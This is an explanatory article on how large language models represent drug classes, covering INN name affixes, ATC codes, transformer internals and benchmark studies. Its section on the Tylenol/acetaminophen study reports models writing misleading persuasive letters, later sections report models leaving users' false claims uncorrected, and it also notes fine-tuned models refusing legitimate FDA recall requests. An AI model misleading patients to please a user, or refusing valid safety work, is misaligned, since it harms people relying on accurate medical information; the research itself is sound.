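# How large language models represent drug classes, and why it matters for safety

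## Drug classes, drug names and how a language model processes them

A drug class is a group of drugs that share a mechanism of action, a therapeutic use or a chemical structure. Examples include antibiotics, opioids and beta blockers. Doctors and pharmacists depend on drug classes because drugs in the same class tend to have similar benefits and harms, so someone who knows an unfamiliar drug's class can make a fair guess at what it does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make similar guesses. Some of that ability comes from internal representations of drug classes, which are patterns in the numbers a model computes while it processes a drug's name. Researchers study these patterns to find out when to trust a model's answers about medicines. This work is relevant to the advice that patients and clinicians get from models, and to misuse, because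 the same knowledge extends to poisons and controlled drugs.

### Several ways to class a drug

*AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Ogorek, 2025) defines drug class by mechanism of action, therapeutic intent or chemical structure. These criteria do not always produce the same groups. "Beta blocker" refers to a mechanism, since every drug in the class is an antagonist, meaning it blocks a biological target, in this case the receptors through which adrenaline speeds up the heart. "Antidepressant" refers to a use and covers drugs that work in quite different ways. "Biguanide" refers to a chemical structure.

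The law groups drugs in another way. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a cumulative list of official drug names, and according to WHO's *Guidance on the Use of International Nonproprietary Names (INNs) for Pharmaceutical Substances* (2017), an entry shows whether the substance falls under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances or the international list of narcotic drugs. Legal status is a poor guide to pharmacology, since the convention covers both amphetamine, a stimulant, and diazepam, a sedative.

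One drug can belong to several classes. Drugs.com's *Acetylsalicylic Acid (International)* lists aspirin, under its chemical name, as a pain reliever, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug and an antiplatelet agent, which keeps blood platelets from clumping into clots. The label that fits a particular patient depends largely on the dose. Ogorek groups aspirin at 75 to 100 mg a day with the antithrombotic (clot-preventing) drugs, and aspirin above 325 mg with the pain relievers.

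Researchers who need a single official classification for a drug usually use the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system. It sorts active substances into fourteen main groups and subdivides these down to a fifth level, the individual substance. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Structure and principles* illustrates the scheme with metformin, a common diabetes drug whose full code is A10BA02.

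| Code | Group | Type of group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alimentary tract and metabolism | Anatomical |
| A10 | Drugs used in diabetes | Therapeutic |
| A10B | Blood glucose lowering drugs, excluding insulins | Pharmacological |
| A10BA | Biguanides | Chemical |
| A10BA02 | Metformin | Single substance |

So the question "What class is metformin in?" has four correct answers, which differ in type as well as breadth. Other ATC branches mix the criteria differently. Calcium channel blockers have their own group, C08, so the classifiers don't have to decide whether the main indication (the condition a drug is approved to treat) is high blood pressure or coronary heart disease. As a result, an ATC group may contain drugs with many different indications, and drugs with similar uses may be in different groups.

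The basic rule is one code for each route of administration, so that statisticians do not count a product twice, but there are exceptions. Finasteride has one code as a low-strength tablet for baldness and another as a high-strength tablet for an enlarged prostate. Prednisolone, a steroid, has seven codes, for forms that range from enemas to eye drops. Aspirin is heavily used both as an antithrombotic and as an analgesic, so the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology made an explicit exception for it and lets each country decide whether a given aspirin product belongs in B01AC (antithrombotics) or N02BA (analgesics). The centre normally waits until at least two marketed substances fit before it creates a new fourth-level group, so an innovative drug often starts out in a group labelled "other".

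Anyone who grades a language model against ATC codes adopts these decisions. A model that answers "pain reliever" for aspirin is pharmacologically correct but fails a test whose key contains only the antithrombotic code. The designers built ATC for statistics on drug use, and Ogorek notes that it is not suitable for deciding whether one drug can replace another.

### Class effects and drug-specific effects

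A class effect is a benefit or harm that members of a class share, usually because they act on the same target. *Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems* (Balocco, Aronson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs that block tumour necrosis factor, a protein involved in inflammation. Doctors first noticed that infliximab could reactivate tuberculosis, and the whole class turned out to carry the same risk. A drug-specific effect occurs with one member of a class, or is much stronger with that member than with the rest. It can come from a detail of the molecule, the way the body breaks the drug down, or a secondary target that nobody knew about when the drug went on sale.

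Cerivastatin, which Bayer sold as Baycol, is the standard cautionary example of a drug that carries more risk than others in its class. It was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol by inhibiting an enzyme the body needs to make it. All statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can be fatal. When Bayer withdrew Baycol, it told doctors that rhabdomyolysis had been reported more often with Baycol than with other statins, especially in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another lipid-lowering drug (FDA, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)*, 2001). Balocco and colleagues report that investigators had by then attributed 52 deaths worldwide to the drug. The rate of fatal rhabdomyolysis was 3.16 per million prescriptions, compared with 0.19 for other statins.

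Those figures don't show how often the harm occurred among people who took the drugs, since one patient may fill many prescriptions. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (Graham and colleagues, 2004) measured this using insurance claims from 11 American health plans. Of 252,460 patients, 24 were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis during treatment. The average rate was 0.44 cases per 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one person treated for one year) for atorvastatin, pravastatin and simvastatin taken alone, and 5.34 for cerivastatin alone. Twenty-four cases are few to divide among several drugs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the twelvefold gap agrees with the pattern in the death reports. The rate was far higher for cerivastatin combined with gemfibrozil, which Science News' *Dangerous Practices* reports from Graham as more than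 one case a year for every ten people treated.

*Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* (2025) lists seven other statins that are still available worldwide, including the three in Graham's comparison. In *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* (2025), an analysis of side-effect reports to the FDA, the odds that a report mentioned rhabdomyolysis were 69% lower for atorvastatin and 82% lower for lovastatin than for simvastatin. Such reports are voluntary and incomplete, so these odds are weaker evidence than Graham's rates, but they suggest that "statin" is still a coarse label for muscle risk.

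Cerivastatin posed the same kind of danger as related drugs, but to a greater degree. The diabetes drug troglitazone posed a different kind of danger from its relatives. Balocco and colleagues report that it left the market in 2000 after 90 cases of liver failure, a toxicity not seen with rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which act on the same receptor. Someone who reasoned from drug class alone would have underestimated the danger of cerivastatin and missed that of troglitazone.

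### Why drug names carry class affixes

Cerivastatin, atorvastatin and pravastatin were given the same ending on purpose. Each is an international nonproprietary name (INN), the official generic name that WHO selects for a substance and places in the public domain. A typical INN combines an arbitrary beginning with a standard part that marks the drug's pharmacological group, such as -statin for the statins or -olol for the beta blockers. The INN system began operating in 1953, and by 2017 it had about 9,300 names and was growing by about 160 a year.

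WHO calls this standard part a "stem". Researchers who study language models tend to follow linguists, who call the class-bearing part an affix and the rest of the name the stem. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to drug names, uses the terms this way. In this usage, pravastatin consists of the stem prava- and the affix -statin.

WHO had practical reasons for the scheme. Some countries had at first made generic names by shortening chemical ones, but so many molecules contain phenol, chlorine or methyl groups that distinct names soon ran short. A name that identifies a group of similarly acting drugs is also more useful to the people who prescribe and dispense them. A longer affix can narrow the meaning of a shorter one it contains. In montelukast, an asthma drug, -ast marks an anti-allergic or anti-inflammatory drug that is not an antihistamine,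 and -lukast narrows this to leukotriene receptor antagonists. WHO still updates its list of affixes, and published an addendum, *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024*, in February 2026.

Many drug names do not follow the scheme. WHO does not select new names for substances with long-established ones, so morphine and codeine have no official affix. It also asks that trademarks not contain the affixes, to avoid confusion and to keep each series of names free for later drugs. A person or a language model therefore cannot tell from the spelling of the brand name "Baycol" that the drug is a statin, and must have learned what Baycol is.

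An affix is good evidence of a drug's class but not proof. Stanozolol ends in -olol but is an anabolic steroid. Labetalol and carvedilol are beta blockers without the standard ending. Sirolimus and tacrolimus share an affix but suppress the immune system through different targets, while ciclosporin acts on the same target as tacrolimus despite having a very different name. Balocco and colleagues trace part of this inconsistency to the early years of the programme, when affixes were often based on chemical structure; newer ones are mostly based on mechanism.

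*Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) estimated how common such problems are by checking a random sample of 71 single-word names against WHO's own reference book. Twenty-eight, or about 40%, were either missing from the book or listed as lacking the preferred affix. The sample is small, and a missing entry does not make a name misleading, so this figure is best read as an upper limit. The paper also describes other sources of confusion. The letters vir mark antivirals and can appear anywhere in a name, but they also occur by chance in virginiamycin, which is not an antiviral. The endings -micin and -mycin both denote antibacterials, and the spelling depends on which genus of microbe the drug came from.

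Bryan and colleagues also found that the system's two aims conflict. WHO wants names to be distinctive, but a shared affix makes them more alike. The researchers compared their sample with more than 7,000 names and counted how many single-letter changes would turn one name into another. Of the 19 pairs that were two changes apart, 84% shared an affix. Siplizumab and teplizumab, two antibodies that act on the immune system, differ only in their first two letters. Confusing similar names can be fatal. In one case they cite, a nurse gave an elderly man hydromorphone instead of morphine, and he died of respiratory arrest on his way home.

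Drug-name affixes give a language model an unusually regular link between spelling and meaning. A model that has learned to link -olol with beta blockers can correctly classify a drug that appears only rarely in its training data, but the same link leads it to misclassify stanozolol as a beta blocker. With real names, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the affix or from facts about the drug, so some researchers, including Mo and colleagues, also test models on invented names.

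### One drug name inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which the model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the text is "Pravastatin lowers", a plausible next word is "cholesterol".

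Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. It might cut "Pravastatin" into "Pra", "va" and "statin". A different tokenizer might produce "Prav" and "astatin", a split that doesn't match where the official affix begins. The cuts depend on how often strings of letters occur in text, not on pharmacology.

The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. In current models the list runs to thousands of numbers. At this point the numbers for "statin" are the same in every sentence. Context enters through a stack of layers, each of which contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both blocks work by addition. If x is the list of numbers for one token when it enters a layer, the layer computes

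m = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x′ = m + MLP(m)

and passes x′ on to the next layer. Researchers call the list of numbers at a given layer an activation. The running total that each token carries up through the layers, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream.

Each attention block contains several heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each one before it, and the weights add up to one. The head then multiplies each of those tokens' activations by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a head processing "statin" might put most of its weight on "Pra" and "va", combining the pieces of the name. Information flows only forwards, so "Pra" can receive nothing from "statin", and the model can have the whole name available only from its last token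 onwards. Class affixes usually come at the end of the name, so the information they give about the class is also usually missing until then.

The MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the activation by a first learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation of this as memory retrieval, in which the first matrix contains pattern detectors and each detector that responds adds its own stored vector to the stream. For example, a hypothetical detector might respond to names that end in -statin, and its vector might make words about cholesterol more likely to follow. Nobody builds such detectors by hand, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given model contains this one.

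After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation of the last token, here "lowers", by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 4 for "cholesterol", 2 for "blood" and 1 for "pain", their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

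If a model represents the class of pravastatin at all, it does so in a pattern spread across the numbers in the residual stream, not in a dedicated "drug class" field. The additive structure helps researchers look for this pattern because, apart from a rescaling step, they can split the score for "cholesterol" into the contributions of each head and each MLP block.

### Three questions to keep apart

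Claims that a model "knows" a drug's class run together three questions that need different evidence.

A drug's class is decodable if someone can read it from the model's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "statin" or "beta blocker", from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the reason may be trivial. The activation for the last token of pravastatin probably carries traces of the word's spelling, and a probe can learn that -statin means statin without using any pharmacological information in the model.

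A model causally uses drug-class information if changing that information changes its answer. Even if researchers can read a statin signal perfectly from the model's activations, the model could still complete "Pravastatin lowers" from sentences about pravastatin that it memorised in training. Erasing the signal would then make no difference. To test for causal use, researchers have to intervene on the model. In activation patching, for example, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

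Whether the model applies a class correctly to an individual drug depends on facts about medicines as well as facts about the model, so measuring activations can't settle it alone. Someone has to compare the model's answers with what is true of each drug, including any exceptions to the class. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attribute the properties of one drug to another with the same affix. A strong and active class representation may encourage that mistake. For example, a model could have a clear representation of statins, use it in every answer about them, and for that reason attribute atorvastatin's safety record to cerivastatin.

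The third question matters most for patients. A wrong class can lead to the wrong treatment, for example if a model mistook stanozolol for a beta blocker and suggested it for high blood pressure. Errors from an overly broad class are harder to notice, because most of what the class implies is true. Such a class can hide a contraindication (a condition in which a drug must not be given because of the risk of harm) that applies to one drug but not to related ones. In 2001, the average risk of muscle damage for other statins would have understated the risk for a patient on cerivastatin about twelvefold, and by even more if the patient also took gemfibrozil. Ignoring classes would be no safer. A doctor who treated each tumour necrosis factor inhibitor as unrelated to the others might have waited for each new one to reactivate tuberculosis in a patient before taking precautions.

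## Question-and-answer tests of drug-class knowledge

The simplest way to find out whether a language model knows a drug's class is to ask it. Researchers have used tests ranging from a choice between two compounds to a full licensing exam for pharmacists. Interpreting a score requires knowing the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing. It is 50% on a two-choice test and close to zero when the model must give a full ATC code, which has thousands of possible values.

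### Choosing between two compounds

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a two-choice test from the US National Library of Medicine's lists of compounds with a given pharmacological action. Each question names a class and offers one compound from that class and one drawn at random. The correct option is sometimes A and sometimes B, and the researchers take the option the model scores higher as its answer. They chose this format partly because an open question such as "Name a vasoconstrictor" has many correct answers. They also wanted to avoid scoring drug names token by token, since a name's first or last token may not identify the drug.

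| Model | Type | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | Biomedical | 0.600 | 0.20 |
| BioMistral-7B | Biomedical | 0.860 | 0.72 |
| Gemma3-4B | General | 0.860 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0.900 | 0.80 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Biomedical | 0.920 | 0.84 |

The last column assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 0.90 corresponds to k = 0.80. All five models are small and can be downloaded by anyone, and four date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

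The wrong options are often easy to rule out. In the paper's example, the model must pick the vasoconstrictor, a drug that narrows blood vessels, from ergotamine, a migraine drug, and araldite, a glue resin. Recognising that araldite is not a medicine is enough to answer correctly. If the other option had been propranolol, a beta blocker that doctors also prescribe for migraine, answering would have required some knowledge of how ergotamine works. In another prompt, the model must pick the central nervous system stimulant from viomycin, an antibiotic, and 4-fluoroamphetamine, which has "amphetamine" in its name. Some random pairs will be hard, especially as the library's lists include obscure research compounds as well as approved drugs. Even so, a score of 0.90 shows only that the model can usually tell a member of a class from an unrelated substance.

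A correct answer also does not show how the model reached it. The model might have a general representation of vasoconstrictors, or it might only have memorised a sentence about ergotamine and blood vessels. More questions of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities, because a model that had memorised many unconnected facts could answer them just as well as one with a general representation. Khwaja and colleagues therefore used the accuracy test only as a first check before examining the models' activations.

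### Assigning official codes

In July 2024, the researchers in Ogorek's study of ATC coding gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, 200 entries drawn at random from the records of a pill dispenser used in Canada and the United States. Each entry gave a daily dose and a drug name as recorded in the database, often with the manufacturer's name. GPT-4o had to supply the most likely second-level ATC group, such as A10 for diabetes drugs, and the next most likely one. Because there are dozens of groups, guessing would have scored close to zero. The researchers graded 175 answers (87.5%) as perfect, 10 as having a minor problem and 15 as having a major one.

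A program that searched Google for each drug name and took the most common ATC code in the results gave 165 acceptable answers (82.5%). The comparison is rough, because the program had to find only one suitable group and was not given the information that the products were all tablets or capsules. But if this method can find most of the right codes, a correct code is weak evidence that a model understands the drug.

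The aspirin result was more revealing. Ogorek used aspirin to develop the instructions because its group depends on the dose. The first version asked only for codes, and GPT-4o put antithrombotics first even for twelve 325 mg tablets a day, far above the dose used to prevent clots. Telling it to prioritise the dose made no difference. It answered correctly once the instructions asked it to reason step by step before giving a code. GPT-4o had evidently learned what high-dose aspirin is for, but did not use that knowledge when it answered without reasoning first.

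Several major errors involved brand names. GPT-4o did not recognise Mya, a Canadian contraceptive, and it mistook Statex, a Canadian brand of morphine, for a statin, a type of cholesterol drug. Ogorek attributes the second mistake to the similar spelling but could not reproduce it, so this single error proves little.

*Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (Chen, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how much the spelling of a name matters. Models were led down the ATC hierarchy one level at a time, starting with a choice among the fourteen main groups. GPT-4o reached the exact code for 78.4% of product names from Health Canada, but only 39.4% of those from RABBITS, a collection that tests whether models treat brand and generic names alike. In the Canadian set, 43.0% of product names contained the generic name or formed part of it, compared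 with 1.4% in RABBITS. Because the options at the last step included generic names, a model could often pick the right one for a Canadian product by matching letters.

GPT-4o did much better at the broadest level, choosing the right main group for 81.8% of the RABBITS names, compared with about 7% by guessing. It often placed a product in the right area of medicine but got the more specific levels of the code wrong. A test that accepts only the full code would miss this partial knowledge, which may be enough to tell a heart drug from an antibiotic but not to give advice about either.

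Chen, Gamble and colleagues also tried removing the names from the options, leaving only the codes. On the Canadian products, exact matches by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 60.3% to 40.0%, while its accuracy on the main group hardly changed. The model must therefore have memorised part of the code system, which is knowledge of how drugs are coded more than of pharmacology. All these results come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but tests of newer models on brand names face the same problem of matching letters.

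### A pharmacist licensing examination

In April 2026, Huang, Sun and Liu gave five chatbots the 480 questions of the 2024 Chinese National Pharmacist Licensing Examination (*A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, 2026). All five scored above the 60% pass mark: Kimi 2.6 scored 89.6%, Doubao 2.0 89.0%, DeepSeek V3.2 87.3%, Qwen 3.5 77.9% and ChatGPT 5.4 72.5%. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant.

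Most questions had five options and one right answer, so a guess would be right 20% of the time. Questions in the law and regulation paper had four options, which raises the chance to 25%. Forty questions had two or more right answers, and the examiners gave credit only for the complete set. Five options allow 26 such sets, so a guess would be right about 4% of the time. The average score of 69% on these questions is therefore more impressive than it looks beside the 89% on single-answer questions.

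The part of the examination closest to drug classes is a set of 240 matching questions, in which several questions share one list of options. According to Huang and colleagues, examiners commonly use this format to test drug efficacy and classification. The models averaged 81%, and their scores varied more than on the other formats, from 66% for ChatGPT to 92% for Doubao. By subject, the models averaged highest, at 89.5%, on the exam paper about the clinical use of drugs. That exam paper covers both indications and contraindications, and models tend to do worse on contraindications, so the average may hide a weakness there.

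Huang and colleagues ran the test once, in Chinese, and told the models to give only option letters. ChatGPT's lower score may partly reflect the language, and a second run could change the order of models with similar scores. The researchers also checked whether the examination was in the models' training data. No model could reproduce any of 30 sampled questions word for word, and a search found no complete copy online, but the researchers could not rule out that fragments were included. A model that had memorised some of the questions would score well on them even without general knowledge of the drug classes involved.

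### From facts about one drug to conclusions about another

Several researchers have tested whether models can reason from what they know about a drug. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) first checked whether GPT-4o could describe how a drug acts on a disease. It offered a mechanism for 85% of 1,000 real drug–disease pairs and correctly offered none for 98% of 1,000 pairs without one. The 85% figure is generous because any mechanism counted as correct. When they compared the answers with a reference database, only 37% of the intermediate steps matched, although 90% of the links they could compare ran in the right direction. They think many mismatches were different descriptions of the same mechanism.

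The researchers then asked five models about imaginary patients in whom one link of a drug's mechanism had changed. In one case, a protein that acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, acts on had a new effect, and the model had to work out that the drug would now be useful against high blood pressure. In other cases, the researchers broke or reversed a link and offered four possible consequences. Guessing would score 25%, or 50% where they accepted two of the four. The models did better when the prompt described the normal mechanism than when they had to recall it. They did much worse when the change affected a link deep in the chain than when it affected the drug's own first step.

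This last result means that a model can link a drug to its first target, and so to its class, but fail to follow the consequences from there to the disease. The study tested GPT-4o, three early OpenAI reasoning models and the small Qwen3-4B. These models are now old, and stronger ones may follow longer chains.

Drug interactions offer another test, since two drugs can interact because they share a target or because the same enzyme breaks both of them down. For *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 565,731 recorded interactions among 1,900 approved drugs. In their hardest test, neither drug in a pair appears in the interactions used for training, although a language model will have read about many of these drugs in its original training text. The researchers added an equal number of pairs with no recorded interaction, some of which may still interact.

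The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen interacting pair a higher score than a randomly chosen pair from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. Eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 0.509 over five kinds of prompt. Many gave nearly the same answer every time. The Gemma models output "no" for almost everything, and most of the Qwen models output "yes". On a subset of 800 drugs, GPT-4o reached 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached 0.751. A Llama model with a billion parameters reached 0.776 after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The comparison is not exact, because the researchers prompted the two commercial models for a probability but read the open models' scores for "yes" and "no" directly.

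The fine-tuned model's prompts listed some of each drug's targets, enzymes and transporters. When two drugs shared one of these in a way that could explain the interaction, the model found 89% of the interactions that change how much drug reaches the body's tissues and 93% of those that change the drug's effect. Without such a shared link, it found 40% and 62%. For interactions with a shared link that change how much drug reaches the tissues, replacing the names of the targets, enzymes and transporters with a placeholder lowered AUC by 0.08, whereas hiding the drug names made no clear difference. In these cases the model seems to have compared two lists in the prompt, so its success is not evidence that it had stored the relationship between the drugs.

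A synonym test supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues replaced both drug names in 556 pairs with other names for the same drugs and checked whether the model's "yes" or "no" stayed the same. If the model recognised the drugs, the new names should have made no difference. A version of the model that saw only names gave the same answer for 73.0% of the pairs, compared with 84.6% for a version that also saw the listed facts.

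Agreement of 73% is some way from a stable judgement, since two unrelated sets of evenly divided answers would agree half the time. The researchers reasonably conclude that the version with the facts does not depend on memorised names, but much of its stability came from the prompt, because the facts stayed the same when the names changed. The version with names only often reached different conclusions for different spellings of the same drug. This model had only a billion parameters, and a larger one might be steadier.

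### Two names for one drug

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model can hold a fact without using it. The researchers chose 50 drugs, some common in training text and some rare, each with one brand name and one generic name. The same group had earlier found that five models could match these names almost perfectly. They then asked each model to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. A news release from the lead researchers' institution, Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, gives the example of Tylenol and acetaminophen, which are the same painkiller.

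GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time, though a model that used what it knew would have objected. Llama3-8B wrote it in 47 of 50 cases and Llama3-70B in 29. (The news release gives 42% as the lowest rate of compliance, but in the paper this is Llama3-70B's refusal rate.) The researchers then changed the prompt in two ways, by telling the model that it could refuse and by telling it to recall first how the brand and generic names were related.

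| Model | Refusals of the plain request (of 50) | Refusals with both changes (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | At least 33 |

On its own, permission to refuse raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but it did little for the Llama models. With both changes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained in all 47 refusals that the two names meant the same drug. Llama3-8B, by contrast, refused in 33 cases without giving the correct reason, so it may have responded to the permission without connecting it to the fact. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that the combined prompt is hard to use in practice because someone has to know in advance which fact the model will need.

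Fine-tuning avoids that problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of such requests, each paired with a good refusal written by one of the GPT models. They then tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, of which 79 gave the right reason. Llama3-8B's rose from 30, none of which gave the right reason, to 99, of which 70 did. Refusals also rose for false requests about singers, writers and places with two names. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

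The training examples contained none of the cancer drugs, so they can't have taught the models which of those names belong together. In most cases, the models must already have had that information, and fine-tuning made it affect their replies. But some of the improvement may have come from a cruder rule, such as refusing any request to replace one product with another. Between a fifth and a third of the refusals lacked the right reason. Of 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real FDA safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama3-8B carried out 12. The researchers describe this as a good balance between safety and usefulness. Twenty cases is a small sample, but a system that refused two in five valid safety notices would be a poor tool for a pharmacist.

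The recalls also show that the original request is not always absurd. A contaminated batch or a different inactive ingredient can make one manufacturer's product less safe than another with the same active substance. A careful model might write such a letter if it had evidence of a problem like this, but the prompts supplied none. Even with that evidence, a persuasive letter would mislead patients if it didn't mention that the two drugs have the same active substance.

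These results limit what a question-and-answer test can establish. A model that correctly answers "Is Tylenol acetaminophen?" may fail to use the fact moments later when writing a letter, and a model that gives a wrong or misleading answer may still contain the right information. Both cases reflect the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information that causally affects its output. Outside observers can detect this difference only by asking for the same fact in more than one way.

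The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates should not be applied to current systems, but research from 2026 suggests that the underlying problem has persisted. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) presents models with 300 false claims from 21 fields, first alone and then inside routine tasks whose instructions discourage unrequested comments. It reports that models commonly correct a claim when it appears alone but leave it uncorrected when it appears in a task. The instructions probably explain some of these omissions, but people do give such instructions at work.

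Greater capability may help only in part. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to patients' mistaken beliefs, cites work by Christophe and colleagues in which larger models were better at resisting false beliefs, but models that reason before they answer sometimes justified the user's mistake. The step-by-step reasoning that corrected GPT-4o's answer about aspirin may therefore be less reliable when the user starts from a false premise.

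## What reference texts say about benefits and contraindications, and what models learn

The models that wrote misleading letters about Tylenol had learned the relevant fact but failed to use it, whereas a model may never have learned a drug's contraindications, the conditions that rule out its use. Models learn about medicines from text, and most writing about a drug concentrates on what it treats. If contraindications are mentioned less often, models have fewer chances to learn them, and their answers may be least reliable where a mistake does the most harm. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) looked for this imbalance in reference texts and then for a matching gap in language models.

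### Comparing each drug with itself

Older audits found that Wikipedia's drug articles were accurate but often lacked contraindications and interactions. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, checked German articles against pharmacology textbooks and found 99.7% of the statements correct, with similar results in English. Heilman, Kemmann and colleagues (2011), in *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion*, describe an audit that found answers to 40% of a set of drug questions in Wikipedia and 82.5% in a professional reference. Even articles with a contraindications section may leave out important cases. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* (2015) reports that most English drug articles had such a section, yet for 1,050 of 1,150 high-priority drug interactions, neither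 drug's article mentioned the other drug.

Rayeed and colleagues tested whether writers omit contraindications more often than indications, which none of the evidence above shows. They took facts from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases as indications, contraindications or off-label uses (uses without formal approval). They found 574 drugs with at least three indications, at least three contraindications and a Wikipedia article of reasonable length, and drew three facts of each kind at random for every drug. They also collected 40 research abstracts per drug from PubMed, a database of medical literature, half from a search about treatment and half from a search about harm. They found an FDA label, the official prescribing document, for 472 of the drugs.

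A program then searched each drug's texts for the name of each disease. It accepted alternative names, so "juvenile diabetes" counted as a mention of type 1 diabetes, but "diabetes" alone did not. Unrelated diseases matched only about 1% of the time on Wikipedia, so chance matches cannot explain the results.

Famous drugs have longer articles and more research papers. A study that compared the indications of famous drugs with the contraindications of obscure ones would partly be measuring fame. Rayeed and colleagues avoid this with a within-drug odds ratio. For each drug, let a be the number of indications that the text mentions and b the number it omits, and let c and d be the same counts for contraindications. If n is the drug's total number of facts, the ratio is

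OR = Σ(a × d / n) ÷ Σ(b × c / n)

where Σ means a sum over all drugs. Every drug here has six facts, so n cancels out. Three imaginary drugs show how the calculation works.

| Imaginary drug | Indications mentioned (of 3) | Contraindications mentioned (of 3) | a × d | b × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 2 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Less known | 1 | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Obscure | 0 | 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

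The ratio is (2 + 3 + 0) ÷ (2 + 0 + 0) = 2.5. The famous drug has the most mentions, but it adds 2 to both the numerator and the denominator, so its fame does not create a gap. The obscure drug adds nothing to either. A ratio of 1 would mean that texts mention a drug's indications and contraindications equally often.

| Text | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Within-drug odds ratio |
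|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

These are odds ratios, and the 2.19 for the combined prose means that it mentions indications about 1.8 times as often as contraindications. The 95% interval for the label runs from 0.88 to 1.25, which is consistent with no difference. Searching PubMed specifically for harms raised the share of contraindications mentioned only from 10.2% to 11.4%, because papers on toxicity rarely list the existing conditions that make a drug unsafe.

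Comparing each drug with itself controls for how well known the drug is, but not for the lengths of its indication and contraindication lists. PrimeKG contains more than three times as many contraindications as indications, and an article that mentions five dangers covers most of a short list but little of a long one. The researchers therefore ran a regression that held the number of facts fixed. The gap in the combined prose remained, but with an odds ratio of only about 1.4. The regression does not compare facts drug by drug, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with 2.19, but it suggests that long lists of contraindications account for a good part of the headline ratio. For drugs with 13 or more facts of the relevant kind, a group that includes over two-thirds of the sampled contraindications, the gap was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

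### Prohibitions and warnings

An article can mention a disease without linking it to the drug in the right way, so Rayeed and colleagues had a language model classify the matching sentences. Four people checked a sample of 160, and the model agreed with the majority on 95.5%. When the researchers counted only sentences that expressed the right relationship, the odds ratio was 2.70 for Wikipedia, 2.09 for PubMed and 0.88 for labels.

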